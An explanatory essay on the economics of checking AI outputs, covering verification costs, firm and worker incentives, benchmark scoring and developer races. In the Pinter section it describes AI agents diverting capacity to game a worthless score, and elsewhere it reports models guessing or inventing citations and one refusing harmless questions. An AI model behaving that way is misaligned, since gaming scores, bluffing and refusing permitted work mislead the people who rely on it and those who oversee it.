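# Why markets underinvest in verifying AI outputs against reality

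## What it means to check an AI output, and what checking costs

Verifying an AI output means finding out whether it is true or whether it works. The output may be an answer, a computer program, a design or advice to act. Models produce all of these quickly and at a falling price, but checking them often still takes a person, a laboratory or a long wait. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) describe a race between the cost of automating a task, which computing power and accumulated knowledge push down, and the cost of verifying the result, which can fall only as far as human time and experience allow. They predict that firms will use unverified work because doing so is profitable, and that other people will bear part of the risk.

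The prediction that markets underinvest in checking AI outputs may be wrong for many markets. A firm loses customers when its program crashes, so it has its own reasons to check. Whether firms check too little depends on what counts as a check, what it costs and who is harmed when nobody checks.

### Three kinds of check

People use "verification" for activities that give very different degrees of assurance. A plausibility check assesses an output only by how it reads. A comparison checks the output against other text or another model's assessment. Verification against reality tests the output against the thing it is about.

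Checking whether an output seems plausible takes the least effort but reveals the least about AI output, because language models are good at producing fluent, reasonable-looking text. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) makes this point about scientific papers, whose reliability nobody can judge from how they read. Comparing the output with another source is more informative. *Alignment Debt* (2025) lists ways people do this in everyday use: they look a claim up in a source they trust, put the question to several models, or ask a local expert. The comparison is only as reliable as the other source, and two models that have learned the same mistake will both repeat it.

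| Output | Plausibility check | Comparison | Verification against reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Read it through | Ask a second model to look for faults | Run it |
| Legal citation | See whether the name and numbers look right | Ask a second chatbot whether the case exists | Find the court's opinion and read it |
| Proposed protein | See whether the sequence resembles known proteins | Score it with structure-prediction models | Make it and measure what it does |
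| Ten-year forecast | Judge the argument | Set it beside other forecasts | Wait ten years |

Reading the court's opinion counts as checking a legal citation against reality, because the citation is a claim about that text. A chatbot's description of the opinion is no substitute, since it is only more text about the opinion.

### Four outputs and their tests

Code is the easiest of the four to test, because anyone with a computer can run a short program, usually within seconds and for almost nothing. Deciding what to run it on is harder. A test covers only the situations that somebody thought of, and some faults appear only once real users arrive. Catalini and colleagues point out that the first widely adopted AI products clustered in chat, images and short bursts of code, where people could judge the output in seconds. Long programs take longer to judge. Murray's *Seeing real value from AI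 depends on being able to verify* describes companies whose staff review AI code line by line while the models write more than anyone can audit, and says that often "the code ships anyway". Even expert line-by-line review is only a plausibility check until somebody runs the program.

A legal citation gives the name of a past case and the volume and page where the court's opinion appears. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, sorted the errors in real court filings into five types:

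- the case does not exist;
- the volume and page belong to a different case;
- the page number within the opinion is wrong;
- the quotation does not match the opinion;
- the opinion does not support the point for which the filer cites it.

A database lookup can expose a missing case or a mismatched name. Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup and Verification API* covers about 18 million citations and handles up to 60 a minute. The nonprofit also offers its case database, CourtListener, free inside the AI assistant Claude (O'Diah, 2026, *CourtListener is now available inside Claude*). But a failed lookup does not prove that a case is invented. CourtListener returned nothing for 132 correct citations in the test material that Liu and colleagues assembled.

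The other three types of error are harder to check because someone has to open the opinion and, for a misstated holding, understand it. Lawyers, clerks and judges still do most of this by hand. Commercial databases charge up to $100 per query, and for many cases they are the only source of the official page numbers. Checking what a cited opinion means can therefore cost a good deal, even when confirming that it exists costs almost nothing.

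A proposed protein has to be tested physically. A binder, for example, is a protein meant to stick to one particular target, as most antibody cancer drugs do. To check one, Adaptyv, a Swiss company that tests protein designs for others, turns the designed sequence into DNA and uses cell machinery to build the protein. In its usual test, the lab fixes the protein to a sensor, passes the target over it at five concentrations, and measures how strongly the two stick together.

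*Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) reports tests by Adaptyv and a second laboratory of proteins designed by two of Anthropic's models. The models had ranked their candidates with structure-prediction software, which is a comparison in the sense used here, and the designs sent for testing came from those that scored well. Of the 1,320 designs with usable measurements, 354 (27%) bound their target. Among the designs that the models ranked first, 49% did. These rates are high for the field, but nearly three in four designs that had scored well on the software still failed in the laboratory. The laboratory test was inconclusive for another 120 designs because their target clumped together during measurement.

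This test is not especially expensive. *VHH design competition results and easymosaic*, a blog post, puts it at about $100 per design. Anthropic's computing budgets were roughly $120 to $330 per delivered design, so checking a design cost no more than generating it. The bigger drawback is delay. Adaptyv promises results in a couple of weeks, though at its launch the company compared protein design to writing code that took 10 weeks and $1,000 to run, according to European Biotechnology's *Adaptyv Biosytems launches protein engineering foundry*.

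Whether a molecule binds is also a narrow question. Adaptyv places binding near the start of a path that continues through manufacture, tests in living cells and evidence in patients. For a medicine, that path takes many years and billions of dollars. Researchers often choose questions that a laboratory can settle quickly. Scientific American reports that when OpenAI had a model design experiments, the team worked with a jellyfish protein that glows green, because the glow is a fast and unambiguous signal. Joy Jiao, who leads life sciences research at OpenAI, said that the best possible experiment is hard to design and "also really hard to verify".

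Anyone can check a ten-year forecast, and it may cost very little, but the test can't be sped up, so the result arrives after people have acted on the forecast. The result may also be unclear. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for the track record of old forecasts and learned little, because many were too vague to judge, the information needed to judge them was hard to find, and forecasters had rarely quantified their confidence. Even if a forecast does include a probability, one outcome may not be enough to judge it. If a model gives an event a 70% chance and the event does not happen, the forecast may still have been a good one, and only a long series of forecasts would show it.

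Few people have scored such a series. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) describes one review of predictions made in 1967 for the year 2000. About 80% of the predictions about computers and communication proved correct, compared with less than half in every other field, and a user in 1967 could not have known which field to trust.

The usual substitute for waiting for the outcome is to check whether a forecaster's answers are consistent with each other. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka and Sudhir (2024) give the example of a model that assigns both main American parties a 60% chance of winning the same election. At least one of those numbers must be wrong, and we can tell before the vote. They found that models with more consistent answers also tended to be more accurate, so consistency is some evidence of accuracy,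 though a perfectly consistent forecaster can still be wrong.

### Checking an output and evaluating a model

Each of these checks concerns a single output. Evaluating a model, by contrast, measures its performance over many tasks, usually before release. For example, the *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, by the outside evaluator SecureBio, compares an OpenAI model's scores on tests of biological knowledge and skill with those of experts with doctorates.

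An evaluation measures how often a model makes errors but doesn't show which citations in a new brief are wrong. Liu and colleagues gave 92 legal drafting prompts to eight versions of ChatGPT, released between 2023 and 2025, and looked up more than 8,000 citations. The best version invented or mismatched 1.23% of its citations, while the later GPT-5.1 did so for 6.57%. If these errors were independent, a brief with twenty citations from GPT-5.1 would contain at least one error about three times in four. A lawyer would know that the brief probably needed correcting, but would still have to look up all twenty citations to find the errors.

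One evaluation of a model can inform everyone who uses it, but users have to check each output separately. Often every reader of the same output has to repeat the check, since one reader seldom learns what another has already confirmed.

### The chain from developer to third party

Four parties matter in deciding who should check an AI output. The developer builds and sells the model. The deployer is the firm or professional that uses the model to serve others, such as a law firm or a hospital. The user relies on the output, either as the deployer's client or as a member of the public using a chatbot directly. A third party is someone harmed by an output who neither bought nor sold the AI service. One person can be both deployer and user, such as a programmer who runs AI-generated code for private use.

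Court cases show that an error in AI output can harm people other than the person who used the AI. The legal scholar Damien Charlotin keeps a public list of decisions that deal with AI-invented material, and the software vendor Vaquill counted 2,184 cases on it in October 2026. In one, the Supreme Court of Georgia threw out a trial court's order over invented and misrepresented precedents. Charlotin lists the prosecutor and the judge as the AI users. The defendant had no say in how carefully anyone checked, but had to go through the proceeding again. In Quebec, a court annulled an arbitrator's award because it relied on authorities that do not exist, so the parties lost the ruling they had gone to arbitration for.

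More often the harm is smaller, a loss of other people's time. Liu and colleagues observe that when filers skip the check, opposing lawyers, clerks and judges have to do it instead. Some courts have tried to return this work to filers. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a new rule requiring filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately.

Economists have names for the ways such a chain can go wrong. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction, such as the opposing lawyer's wasted afternoon, so the buyer and seller have no reason to count it. A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to stop anyone from using. Canada's free database of court judgments comes close, and because of it a Canadian tribunal could say that finding out whether a case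 exists takes only "a simple search". Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when somebody else will pay for the loss, as when a professional relies on an insurer to cover mistakes. A further difficulty arises when users cannot judge an output's accuracy even after using it, which makes the output a credence good.

### What "underinvest" means

A market underinvests in checking when spending one more dollar on it would prevent more than a dollar of harm, counting harm to everyone. The right amount of checking therefore isn't fixed, but depends on how the cost of the next check compares with the harm it would prevent.

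In *AI-Augmented Research*, Kuhle (2026) describes readers who can ignore a research paper, trust it or pay to verify it, depending on how likely it is to be right. Suppose that using a correct paper is worth $100 to the reader, using a wrong one does $200 of damage, and a check costs $20 and always finds the truth. Trusting a paper with a 10% chance of being wrong then carries $20 of expected damage, which equals the cost of the check, so the reader does best to trust any paper less likely to be wrong than that. The reader does best to ignore a paper with less than a 20% chance of being right, because checking it would cost more than the reader could expect to gain.

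Kuhle's readers count only their own losses. Suppose using a wrong paper also does $200 of damage to other people, such as patients whose doctor relied on it. Counting that damage, a check is worth its cost once the chance of error reaches 5%, rather than 10%. Readers will still trust papers with a 5% to 10% chance of error without checking them, so they underinvest in checks that would save more than they cost.

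Some errors are not worth the cost of finding. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) describes how checking gets more expensive as it goes deeper. Early checks catch the obvious errors, while finding the rest means redoing the calculation or calling in a specialist. But even if every check cost the same, checking could cost more than the harm it prevents. Suppose each of a hundred papers in the example above has a 3% chance of being wrong. Checking them all would cost $2,000 and prevent, on average, $1,200 of harm to the reader and everyone else combined.

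## How much checking a firm chooses to buy

A firm that gets an answer, a design or code from an AI model can discard it, use it as it is, or pay to find out whether it is right. Readers in Kuhle's model face the same choice.

### When a single check pays

Suppose an output has a chance p of being right. Using a right output is worth V to the firm, using a wrong one does damage D, and a check costs c and always finds the truth. On average, the three options pay:

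- discard: 0
- trust: pV − (1 − p)D
- verify: pV − c

A firm that verifies avoids the damage from wrong results, but it pays for the check even when the output is correct. Verifying is better than discarding the output only if pV, the expected value of a correct result, exceeds the cost of the check. It is better than trusting the output only if (1 − p)D, the expected damage from a wrong result, exceeds that cost. With the numbers used earlier (V = $100, D = $200, c = $20), the firm checks outputs that have a 20% to 90% chance of being correct.

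A more expensive check narrows this range from both ends. At $50, the firm checks only outputs with a 50% to 75% chance of being right. At about $67, which is VD/(V + D), no range is left and the firm stops checking. It then judges each output only by its source's record, using everything from sources that are right more than two-thirds of the time and discarding everything from other sources.

Few checks find every error, and weaker checks are worth buying in fewer cases. If the $20 check catches half of the wrong outputs, the firm buys it only for outputs with a 60% to 80% chance of being right.

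Under this rule, a better model can reduce the total gain to everyone because the firm stops checking its outputs. Suppose a model's outputs are right 85% of the time. The firm checks them all, never acts on a wrong one, and earns an average of $65 per output. A new version is right 92% of the time, so the firm stops checking and earns $76. It now acts on the 8 outputs in 100 that are wrong. If each of these also does $200 of damage to other people, they lose an average of $16 per output, and the total gain falls from $65 to $60. If the firm had kept checking the better model, the total would have risen to $72.

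Some evidence suggests that people go easier on sources they trust. Kuhle cites an experiment by Huber and colleagues (2022), who sent referees the same economics paper with different authors listed. When the paper listed only its Nobel laureate author, 23% of referees recommended rejecting it, compared with 65% when it listed only a junior co-author. The experiment recorded the referees' verdicts but not how closely they checked the paper, so it supports the rule only indirectly.

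### From one output to a yearly budget

Catalini and colleagues model the checking budget of a firm that regularly uses AI as a limit on what the firm will pay to check a task. In their model, checking costs more when experts' wages are high or results take a long time to arrive, and less when the checkers are experienced. A higher limit lets the firm check more tasks. The firm chooses the limit that minimizes its spending on checking plus what it expects to pay for faulty work it did not check.

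At the cheapest point, the next bit of checking costs exactly as much as it saves:

C′(B\*) = l(1 − t)L s′(B\*)

The symbols mean the following:

- B is the budget for checking, and B\* is the budget that is cheapest for the firm.
- C(B) is what the firm spends on checking with that budget, and C′ is how fast this spending rises as the budget rises.
- L is the amount of work that the firm gives to AI agents.
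- t is alignment, a number from 0 to 1 for how well the agents' work matches what people wanted. The amount of faulty work is therefore (1 − t)L.
- s(B) is the share of the work that the firm can verify, and s′ is how fast this share grows with the budget.
- l is the priced liability, meaning what a piece of unverified faulty work costs the firm itself.

Catalini and colleagues count insurance requirements and damage to the firm's reputation as priced liability, along with lawsuits. A firm that loses customers over every mistake therefore has a high l even if nobody sues it.

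The firm spends more on checking when it bears more of the cost of failures or gives more work to AI, and less when the AI is better aligned. If l falls by half, each check saves the firm half as much as before. The firm then keeps only the checks that catch the most faulty work per dollar, so its budget shrinks. As l approaches zero, even the first check costs the firm more than it saves, and the budget drops to the lowest level the firm can get away with. The people harmed may still lose as much as before, but the firm doesn't count their losses.

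Catalini and colleagues therefore expect firms to hire expert checkers in healthcare, finance and defense, where failures are expensive for the firm. Where harm is spread thinly over many people or the law is weakly enforced, they expect firms to use work without expert review if checking it is expensive. Their rule also leaves out what other firms learn from one firm's checks.

### A worked example

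Suppose a firm's AI makes 400 errors a year, and each one the firm fails to catch does $5,000 of harm. The firm bears 20% of this harm, or $1,000, in refunds and lost business, and other people bear the remaining $4,000.

Suppose also that spending B dollars a year on checking leaves a fraction exp(−B/100,000) of the errors undetected. Every $69,300 of spending then halves the number of undetected errors. The first $69,300 catches 200 errors, the second catches 100, and the third catches 50.

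The firm's total cost is its spending on checks plus $1,000 for each escaped error:

B + 1,000 × 400 × exp(−B/100,000)

The first dollar of checking prevents 0.004 errors, which saves the firm $4. Later dollars save less because fewer errors are left to find. The firm stops when another dollar of checking would save only $1, which happens when a quarter of the errors remain. It therefore spends 100,000 × ln 4, or about $138,600, and 100 errors remain undetected.

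Counting the full $5,000 cost of each error, instead of $1,000, gives the amount of checking that is cheapest for everyone together. The first dollar of checking now saves $20, and each further dollar saves more than a dollar until one-twentieth of the errors remain. Reaching that point costs $100,000 × ln 20, or about $299,600, and leaves 20 errors.

Checking and harm together cost society about $638,600 a year at the private optimum and about $399,600 at the social optimum. Spending $161,000 more on checks would therefore save society a net amount of about $239,000 a year.

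| Share of harm borne by the firm | Spending on checks | Escaped errors | Total cost to everyone | Avoidable cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $299,600 | 20 | $399,600 | $0 |
| 50% | $230,300 | 40 | $430,300 | $30,700 |
| 20% | $138,600 | 100 | $638,600 | $239,100 |
| 10% | $69,300 | 200 | $1,069,300 | $669,700 |
| 5% | $0 | 400 | $2,000,000 | $1,600,400 |

A firm that bears all the harm chooses the socially optimal amount of checking without outside pressure. This is roughly the position of a company that runs AI-written code only on its own systems and suffers the crashes itself. A firm that bears half the harm comes fairly close to the optimum. As its share falls further, the avoidable cost climbs steeply, and at 5% the firm stops checking. At that share, an escaped error costs the firm $250, so the first dollar spent on checking saves it exactly one dollar and every later dollar saves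 less. At any lower share, even the first dollar saves the firm less than a dollar.

In every row of the table, the firm pays $100,000 for the errors it misses, because as its share of the cost of each error falls, it lets proportionally more errors through. A reader can't tell from that amount alone whether the firm is catching 95% of errors or none.

A better model does not necessarily reduce the number of errors that escape. If the AI makes 200 errors a year instead of 400, the firm halves its checking budget to $69,300, and 100 errors still escape. The firm takes the whole benefit as lower spending on checking until the AI makes fewer than 100 errors a year, when the firm has no checking left to cut. Cutting back is reasonable in itself, since the socially optimal budget also falls, to about $230,300, but the avoidable cost stays at $239,000.

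Cheaper checks help much more. If each check cost a tenth as much, the firm would let only 10 errors through, and the avoidable cost would fall to about $23,900. The firm would also keep checking until its share of the harm fell to 0.5%, instead of 5%. By this reasoning, underinvestment should be mild for short programs, which cost almost nothing to run, and much worse for outputs that take an expert's time to check, even if firms bear the same share of the harm in both cases.

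These results depend on how the cost of checking grows with the number of outputs. The formula assumes that the same money catches the same fraction of errors however many outputs there are, which is about right for an automated test that a firm writes once and runs on everything. If the firm doubles its use of AI, and so makes 800 errors before checking, it raises its checking budget to about $207,900 and still lets only 100 through. But if people have to read every output, checking twice as many equally well takes twice the money. The firm then spends about $277,300, and 200 errors escape.

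### The worker who does the checking

In practice, an employee decides how carefully to check each output, and the employee's stakes differ from the employer's. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* models a worker who can do a task by hand, give it to an AI and check the result, or pass on the AI's result unchecked. The worker weighs the effort against what they personally stand to gain or lose from the outcome, such as a bonus or a reprimand.

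In the paper's standard example, the worker gains 8 units from a success and loses 6 from a failure. The institution gains 14 and loses 12, so it has almost twice as much at stake. It also counts only 30% of the worker's effort against its own payoff. The worker gets 75% of tasks right by hand, while the AI gets 65% right.

A worker might be quick at the task, so that doing it by hand takes only 1 unit of effort, but bad at spotting the AI's errors. This worker does the task by hand, because that is worth 3.5 units on average, while passing on the AI's answer unchecked is worth 3.1.

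The institution then buys a better AI that is right 70% of the time. Passing on its answers is now worth 3.8 units to the worker, so the worker switches, and the share of tasks done correctly falls from 75% to 70%. The institution gets 6.2 units from each task instead of 7.2, which is less than the 6.4 it requires from the worker in the example. The worker knows how accurate the AI is and has made no mistake. With these stakes, the worker gains from switching once the AI is right about 68% of the time, but the institution gains only if the AI is right about 74% of the time.

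The change is sudden because giving half of the tasks to the AI brings the worker exactly half the benefit of giving it all of them. A worker who gains from handing over some tasks therefore gains most from handing over all of them, and a small improvement in the AI can move the worker from giving it none to giving it all. In another version of the paper's model, relying on the AI gets harder the more the worker does it. Workers near the tipping point then give it only some of their tasks, but the institution can still lose.

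The same AI helps a worker who is good at spotting errors. With the AI that is right 65% of the time, the best checker in the example gives it every task and checks the answers. After checking, 81% of the answers are right, which is more than either the worker or the AI gets alone. With the better AI this rises to 83%, even though the worker checks a little less.

In the standard version, the best checker's effort falls gradually as the AI improves. On a scale from 0 to 1, it is 0.79 when the AI is right 65% of the time, 0.19 at 90%, and zero at about 95%. The institution would want some checking to continue until the AI was right more than 99% of the time.

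A firm switches suddenly from checking work to leaving it unchecked when a small check is nearly useless. A programmer who has to build a test environment before running any test gets little from the first hour, so it makes sense to check thoroughly or not at all. In one version of the paper's model, detection follows this pattern. With the other numbers unchanged, the best checker makes a full effort when the AI is right less than about 83% of the time, and no effort above that. As the AI's accuracy passes this point, the share of correct finished work drops from about 91% to 83%. Kuhle's rule produces the same kind of jump because a check under that rule is all or nothing.

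Misjudgment and time pressure make the problem worse. If the quick worker believes that the AI is right 70% of the time when it is right only 65% of the time, the worker switches too early and the share of correct work falls by ten percentage points instead of five. Workers without enough time to do the task by hand may also submit AI answers they would otherwise have avoided. Institutions can counter this by paying workers for the checking itself, if they can observe it. In the model, this leads more workers to check, and AI lowers quality in fewer cases.

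The paper compares its model with records of radiologists reading chest X-rays and uses one clinician as an illustration. Over 38 cases, the clinician working alone matched the experts on all 14 conditions 45% of the time. The AI alone matched them 37% of the time, and the clinician with AI help 40%. AI help cut the clinician's average time per case by about a third. According to the paper's model, the clinician spent most of the remaining time checking but caught only about 9% of the AI's errors. These results are consistent with a weak checker becoming faster but less accurate with AI help, but the drop from 45% to 40% amounts to two cases and could easily be chance.

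### When more checking is not better

In all the models so far, a firm can check more without changing anything outside the firm. Pinter (2026) drops this assumption in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* and finds that owners do not necessarily buy too little verification. Pinter works at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, but wrote the paper in a personal capacity.

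In Pinter's model, each firm owns some AI capacity and lets an AI agent decide how to use it. The agent pursues the firm's profit, but also a score that is worth nothing to the owner, such as one earned by passing tests without solving the underlying problem. So it diverts part of the capacity to increasing that score. This wastes the firm's own resources and raises the chance of a common loss, a disaster that destroys part of the whole economy's output.

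Owners can pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make the score harder to fake. This verification makes cheating less rewarding, so the agent does less of it, whereas the checks in the worked example catch errors after the AI has made them.

Suppose first that every firm keeps its AI capacity fixed and spends a little more on verification. The agents divert less and do more useful work, so firms want more employees to work alongside them. The number of workers in the economy is fixed, so wages rise. Higher wages make useful AI work less profitable, and the agents resume diverting some of the capacity that verification had recovered.

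No owner takes this into account. Each one buys verification until the last dollar brings in a dollar of extra profit at the current wage. When all owners do the same, the wage goes up and the last dollar brings in less than they expected. Without the risk of a common loss, owners would therefore buy slightly too much verification, and people would be better off if all firms cut back a little together. The loss comes from the extra diversion, not from the higher wages, since workers receive what owners pay.

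The risk of a common loss has the opposite effect. Verification makes the disaster less likely, but an individual owner ignores this benefit because one firm hardly changes the odds. Whether owners buy too little verification or too much depends on which effect is larger. In Pinter's numerical example, agents divert 37% of capacity, and there is about a 4% chance of a disaster that halves everyone's income. The benefit of lower risk is then about four times the loss from higher wages, so owners buy too little. If the risk were much smaller, they could buy too much.

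Nobody has measured the real risk. Pinter asked four language models to estimate it for an imaginary population of 10,000 software firms. Their central guesses imply a 0.1% to 1.3% chance per year of a disaster that destroys at least 5% of output, but some of their more pessimistic scenarios imply chances above 60%.

The objection also holds only if so many firms change their checking at once that wages move, and if AI agents respond to their firm's profits. It leaves out harm to particular outsiders, such as the $4,000 that other people lose from each error in the worked example. Adding that harm would strengthen the case for more checking. But the objection does show that a firm's gain from checking can exceed society's gain, a possibility the simpler models rule out.

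Pinter also examines how owners divide their money between AI capacity and verification. Suppose all firms buy slightly less capacity and spend the savings on verification. Owners had already divided their spending so that the last dollar earned the same in either use, which means a small shift costs them nothing. The agents do as much useful work as before, and the cut comes entirely out of the capacity they were diverting.

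Because useful work stays the same, firms need no more employees than before and wages do not rise. This avoids the effect that made extra verification disappointing. Diversion also falls, which makes a common loss less likely. Agents then expect their firms to keep more of their profits, which makes useful work more attractive and reduces diversion a little further. People are better off, even where adding verification alone would have made them worse off.

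The result holds under several conditions:

- Owners have chosen capacity and verification to suit themselves, taking wages and the common risk as given.
- At that choice, agents still divert some capacity.
- Diversion really does raise the risk of a common loss. Without that risk, the shift gains nothing.
- An increase in diversion does not feed on itself. More diversion makes a disaster more likely, which makes honest work less attractive and leads to still more diversion, but each round has to be smaller than the one before.

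Pinter proves the result only for small shifts. The result also holds in an economy with two industries, including in an industry where more AI capacity would by itself make people better off. Subsidizing verification might not produce the same shift, because firms could take the subsidy and keep all of their AI capacity.

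## Why AI developers spend on capability before checking

Like the firms in Pinter's model, an AI developer divides its money between capability and checking. It can make its next model do more, or find and remove errors in the models it already has.

Spending on capability can win customers whose work no earlier model could do. It also helps build the next model, because AI now does part of the programming and research. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) cite this feedback in *AI Safety and Competition* as one reason a leading developer may pull further ahead.

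The money a developer spends on checking mostly improves work that customers already pay for. The developer earns it back if fewer customers leave, or if buyers pay extra for reliability, which they are unlikely to do when they can't see it. Users and third parties get the rest of the benefit. Yet a developer's checking can be very efficient, because removing one fault from a model saves every user from having to find it in separate outputs.

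### Tests that reward guessing

Developers compare their models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a model therefore never gains by answering "I don't know". Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right earns 0.01 points on average, which is more than the zero for "I don't know".

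Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. Each can answer 60 correctly without guessing and has a 25% chance of guessing each of the remaining 40 correctly. The first answers "I don't know" to those 40 and scores 60. The second guesses and, on average, scores 70 and gives 30 wrong answers. It ranks higher, although a user who relies on it will act on those errors.

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, propose deducting points for wrong answers and stating the deduction in the instructions. If a model should answer only when its confidence exceeds a threshold t, a wrong answer should cost t/(1 − t) points. The average score for answering is then:

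p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering raises a model's expected score only if its chance of being right, p, is greater than the threshold, t. With a threshold of 50%, each wrong answer loses one point, so the guessing model's score falls to 40 while the careful model's stays at 60. With a threshold of 90%, each wrong answer loses nine points, and the guessing model's score falls to −200. Some exams for people, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have used similar deductions.

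Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine marked answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth has a language model grade answers on a scale, but admitting ignorance may still score worse than giving a fair answer that contains invented facts. They argue that adding a separate test for invented facts would not change much, because a model that stopped guessing would lose points on all the other benchmarks.

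Their argument shows how a model should behave to maximize its score, but not how many real errors the scoring causes. Models also start making things up before anyone tunes them for tests. Kalai and colleagues calculate that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a model that has finished only its first stage of training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Scoring helps explain why developers don't remove this guessing later.

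Benchmark scores can also hide unreliability. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 groups of four close variants. Each variant is asked four times, and a model passes a group only if all 16 answers are correct. The five best of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but on average they passed only 86% of the groups.

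Improving consistency may therefore do little to raise a developer's usual scores. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra beat the earlier GPT-6 Astra by one percentage point on single tries, but by nine points on whole groups (92.4% against 83.4%, each with a margin of error of several points). OpenAI made the improvement anyway, so either it values consistency or the improvement was a by-product of greater capability.

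Making a model more consistent can also raise the cost of every answer. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 68% of groups at its highest reasoning setting and 35% at its lowest. A test that required only one right answer in 16 would have shown almost no difference, because the model scored close to 100% at both settings.

These results do not measure the error rate in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. Individual human testers also made mistakes. They answered the original question in each group once and were right 91% of the time.

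Even this test gives no credit for "I don't know", and it counts refusals as failures. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes refused harmless questions, which lowered its share of groups passed from 67% to 63%. Across all 18 models, only about 4% of wrong answers were noncommittal. This fits Kalai and colleagues' account, but models that were confidently mistaken would produce the same pattern.

### Racing against rivals

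Competition can put cautious developers at a disadvantage. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work. Each developer divides limited resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed improves its chance of being first, while putting more into safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but slows the developer down. A catastrophe hurts all the developers, whichever of them causes it.

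A much simpler race shows why developers give up caution. Suppose the first developer to finish wins a prize worth 100, unless its system causes a disaster, in which case every developer loses 100. Each developer's chance of finishing first equals its share of total spending on speed. The chance of disaster equals the fraction of the winner's budget that went to speed, so if the winner spent 20% of its budget on speed, the chance is 20%.

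When two developers compete, each does best by spending 20% on speed if the other does the same. Each then gains 20 on average, which is 40 from its half chance at the prize minus 20 for the risk of disaster. If both cut their spending on speed to 10%, each would still win half the time and gain 35. But a developer that cut its spending alone would win only a third of the time and gain 13, so neither slows down.

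| Number of developers | Share of budget spent on speed | Chance of disaster | Average gain per developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 20% | 20 |
| 3 | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| 5 | 29% | 29% | −14 |

With five developers, each one loses on average, and all would be better off if nobody raced. But a developer that quits while the others continue loses even more, an average of 29 instead of 14, because it gives up its chance at the prize and still faces the 29% risk of disaster.

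Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find similar effects in their fuller model. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Above a critical number, firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, that firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". Giving each firm more resources always speeds up the race, but when there are few firms it can also make the outcome safer, because they put some of the extra resources into safety.

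In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to separate the effect of the prize from the effect of shared risk. In Gan's main scenario, three competing developers take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A shared rule on how much computing power goes to research would stretch this to 69 months. Gan assumes the 18 months and sets the strength of competition so that developers choose that pace.

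Gan attributes 65% of the extra risk of catastrophe that racing creates to the contest for the prize, and the rest to each developer's disregard for the harm it does to others. This assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed; if the chance is 25%, the contest's share falls to 44%. In the main scenario, raising every developer's safety spending from 5% to 25% of computing power would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54%, while the slower common pace would lower it to 4%. Slowing down helps so much because it gives safety knowledge time to build up before the most dangerous systems arrive.

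Economists disagree about whether more competitors make a race more dangerous. In a model by Polborn (2025), the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and adding more makes them less reckless. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) describes conditions in which two rivals hold back without an outside rule. They are more likely to do so when safety research advances quickly, when the danger is greater and when they care more about future profits.

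These models all concern disasters that hurt every developer, so they apply only partly to everyday errors. A wrong tax answer harms the customer and perhaps other people, but not the developer's rivals, who may even gain a customer. Competition therefore also gives developers a reason to check more when customers notice mistakes.

### Revenue now, errors later

A model starts earning money when the developer releases it, but many of its errors emerge only after months of use. The developer may have only a short time to earn that money. Between late July and November 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released 16 of the 18 models that Kelly and colleagues tested.

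Suppose a new model would bring in $60 million a month for six months, until a rival releases a better one. If the rival's release date is fixed, delaying the launch by a month for more testing costs the developer $60 million in sales. Suppose the testing would prevent errors that cost the developer $40 million in refunds and lost customers, and cost other people $160 million. The developer would lose more from the delay than it would save, so it skips the testing. But the testing would prevent $200 million of harm, so it would be worth the delay unless the wait deprived users of more than $140 million in value beyond what they would have paid.

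Without the rival, the developer would still get its six months of sales, but a month later. At an interest rate of 6% a year, the delay would cost it about $2 million. The developer would then run the test for its own benefit, while still ignoring the harm to other people.

Choi and colleagues model this choice with two firms and two periods. A firm can release its product in the first period or spend that period testing, which imperfectly indicates whether the product is safe. If only one firm releases early, it gets a larger share of the market. If the product proves unsafe, the firm can withdraw it, but it pays for only part of the harm already done.

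Two competing firms may both release early even when they would earn more in total by waiting. This is more likely when going first brings a bigger advantage, or when their products are likely to share faults. A head start helps a firm only if its rival's product also turns out to be safe and competes for the same customers. When the products are alike, a firm whose own product is safe can expect its rival's to be safe too, so it has more reason to release first.

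Being first to market gives a developer an advantage, partly because users' questions and corrections help it improve its model, and partly because companies that have built their work around that model must pay to switch. Those switching costs can also protect the developer from the consequences of its errors, because a customer who discovers them late may find it cheaper to stay.

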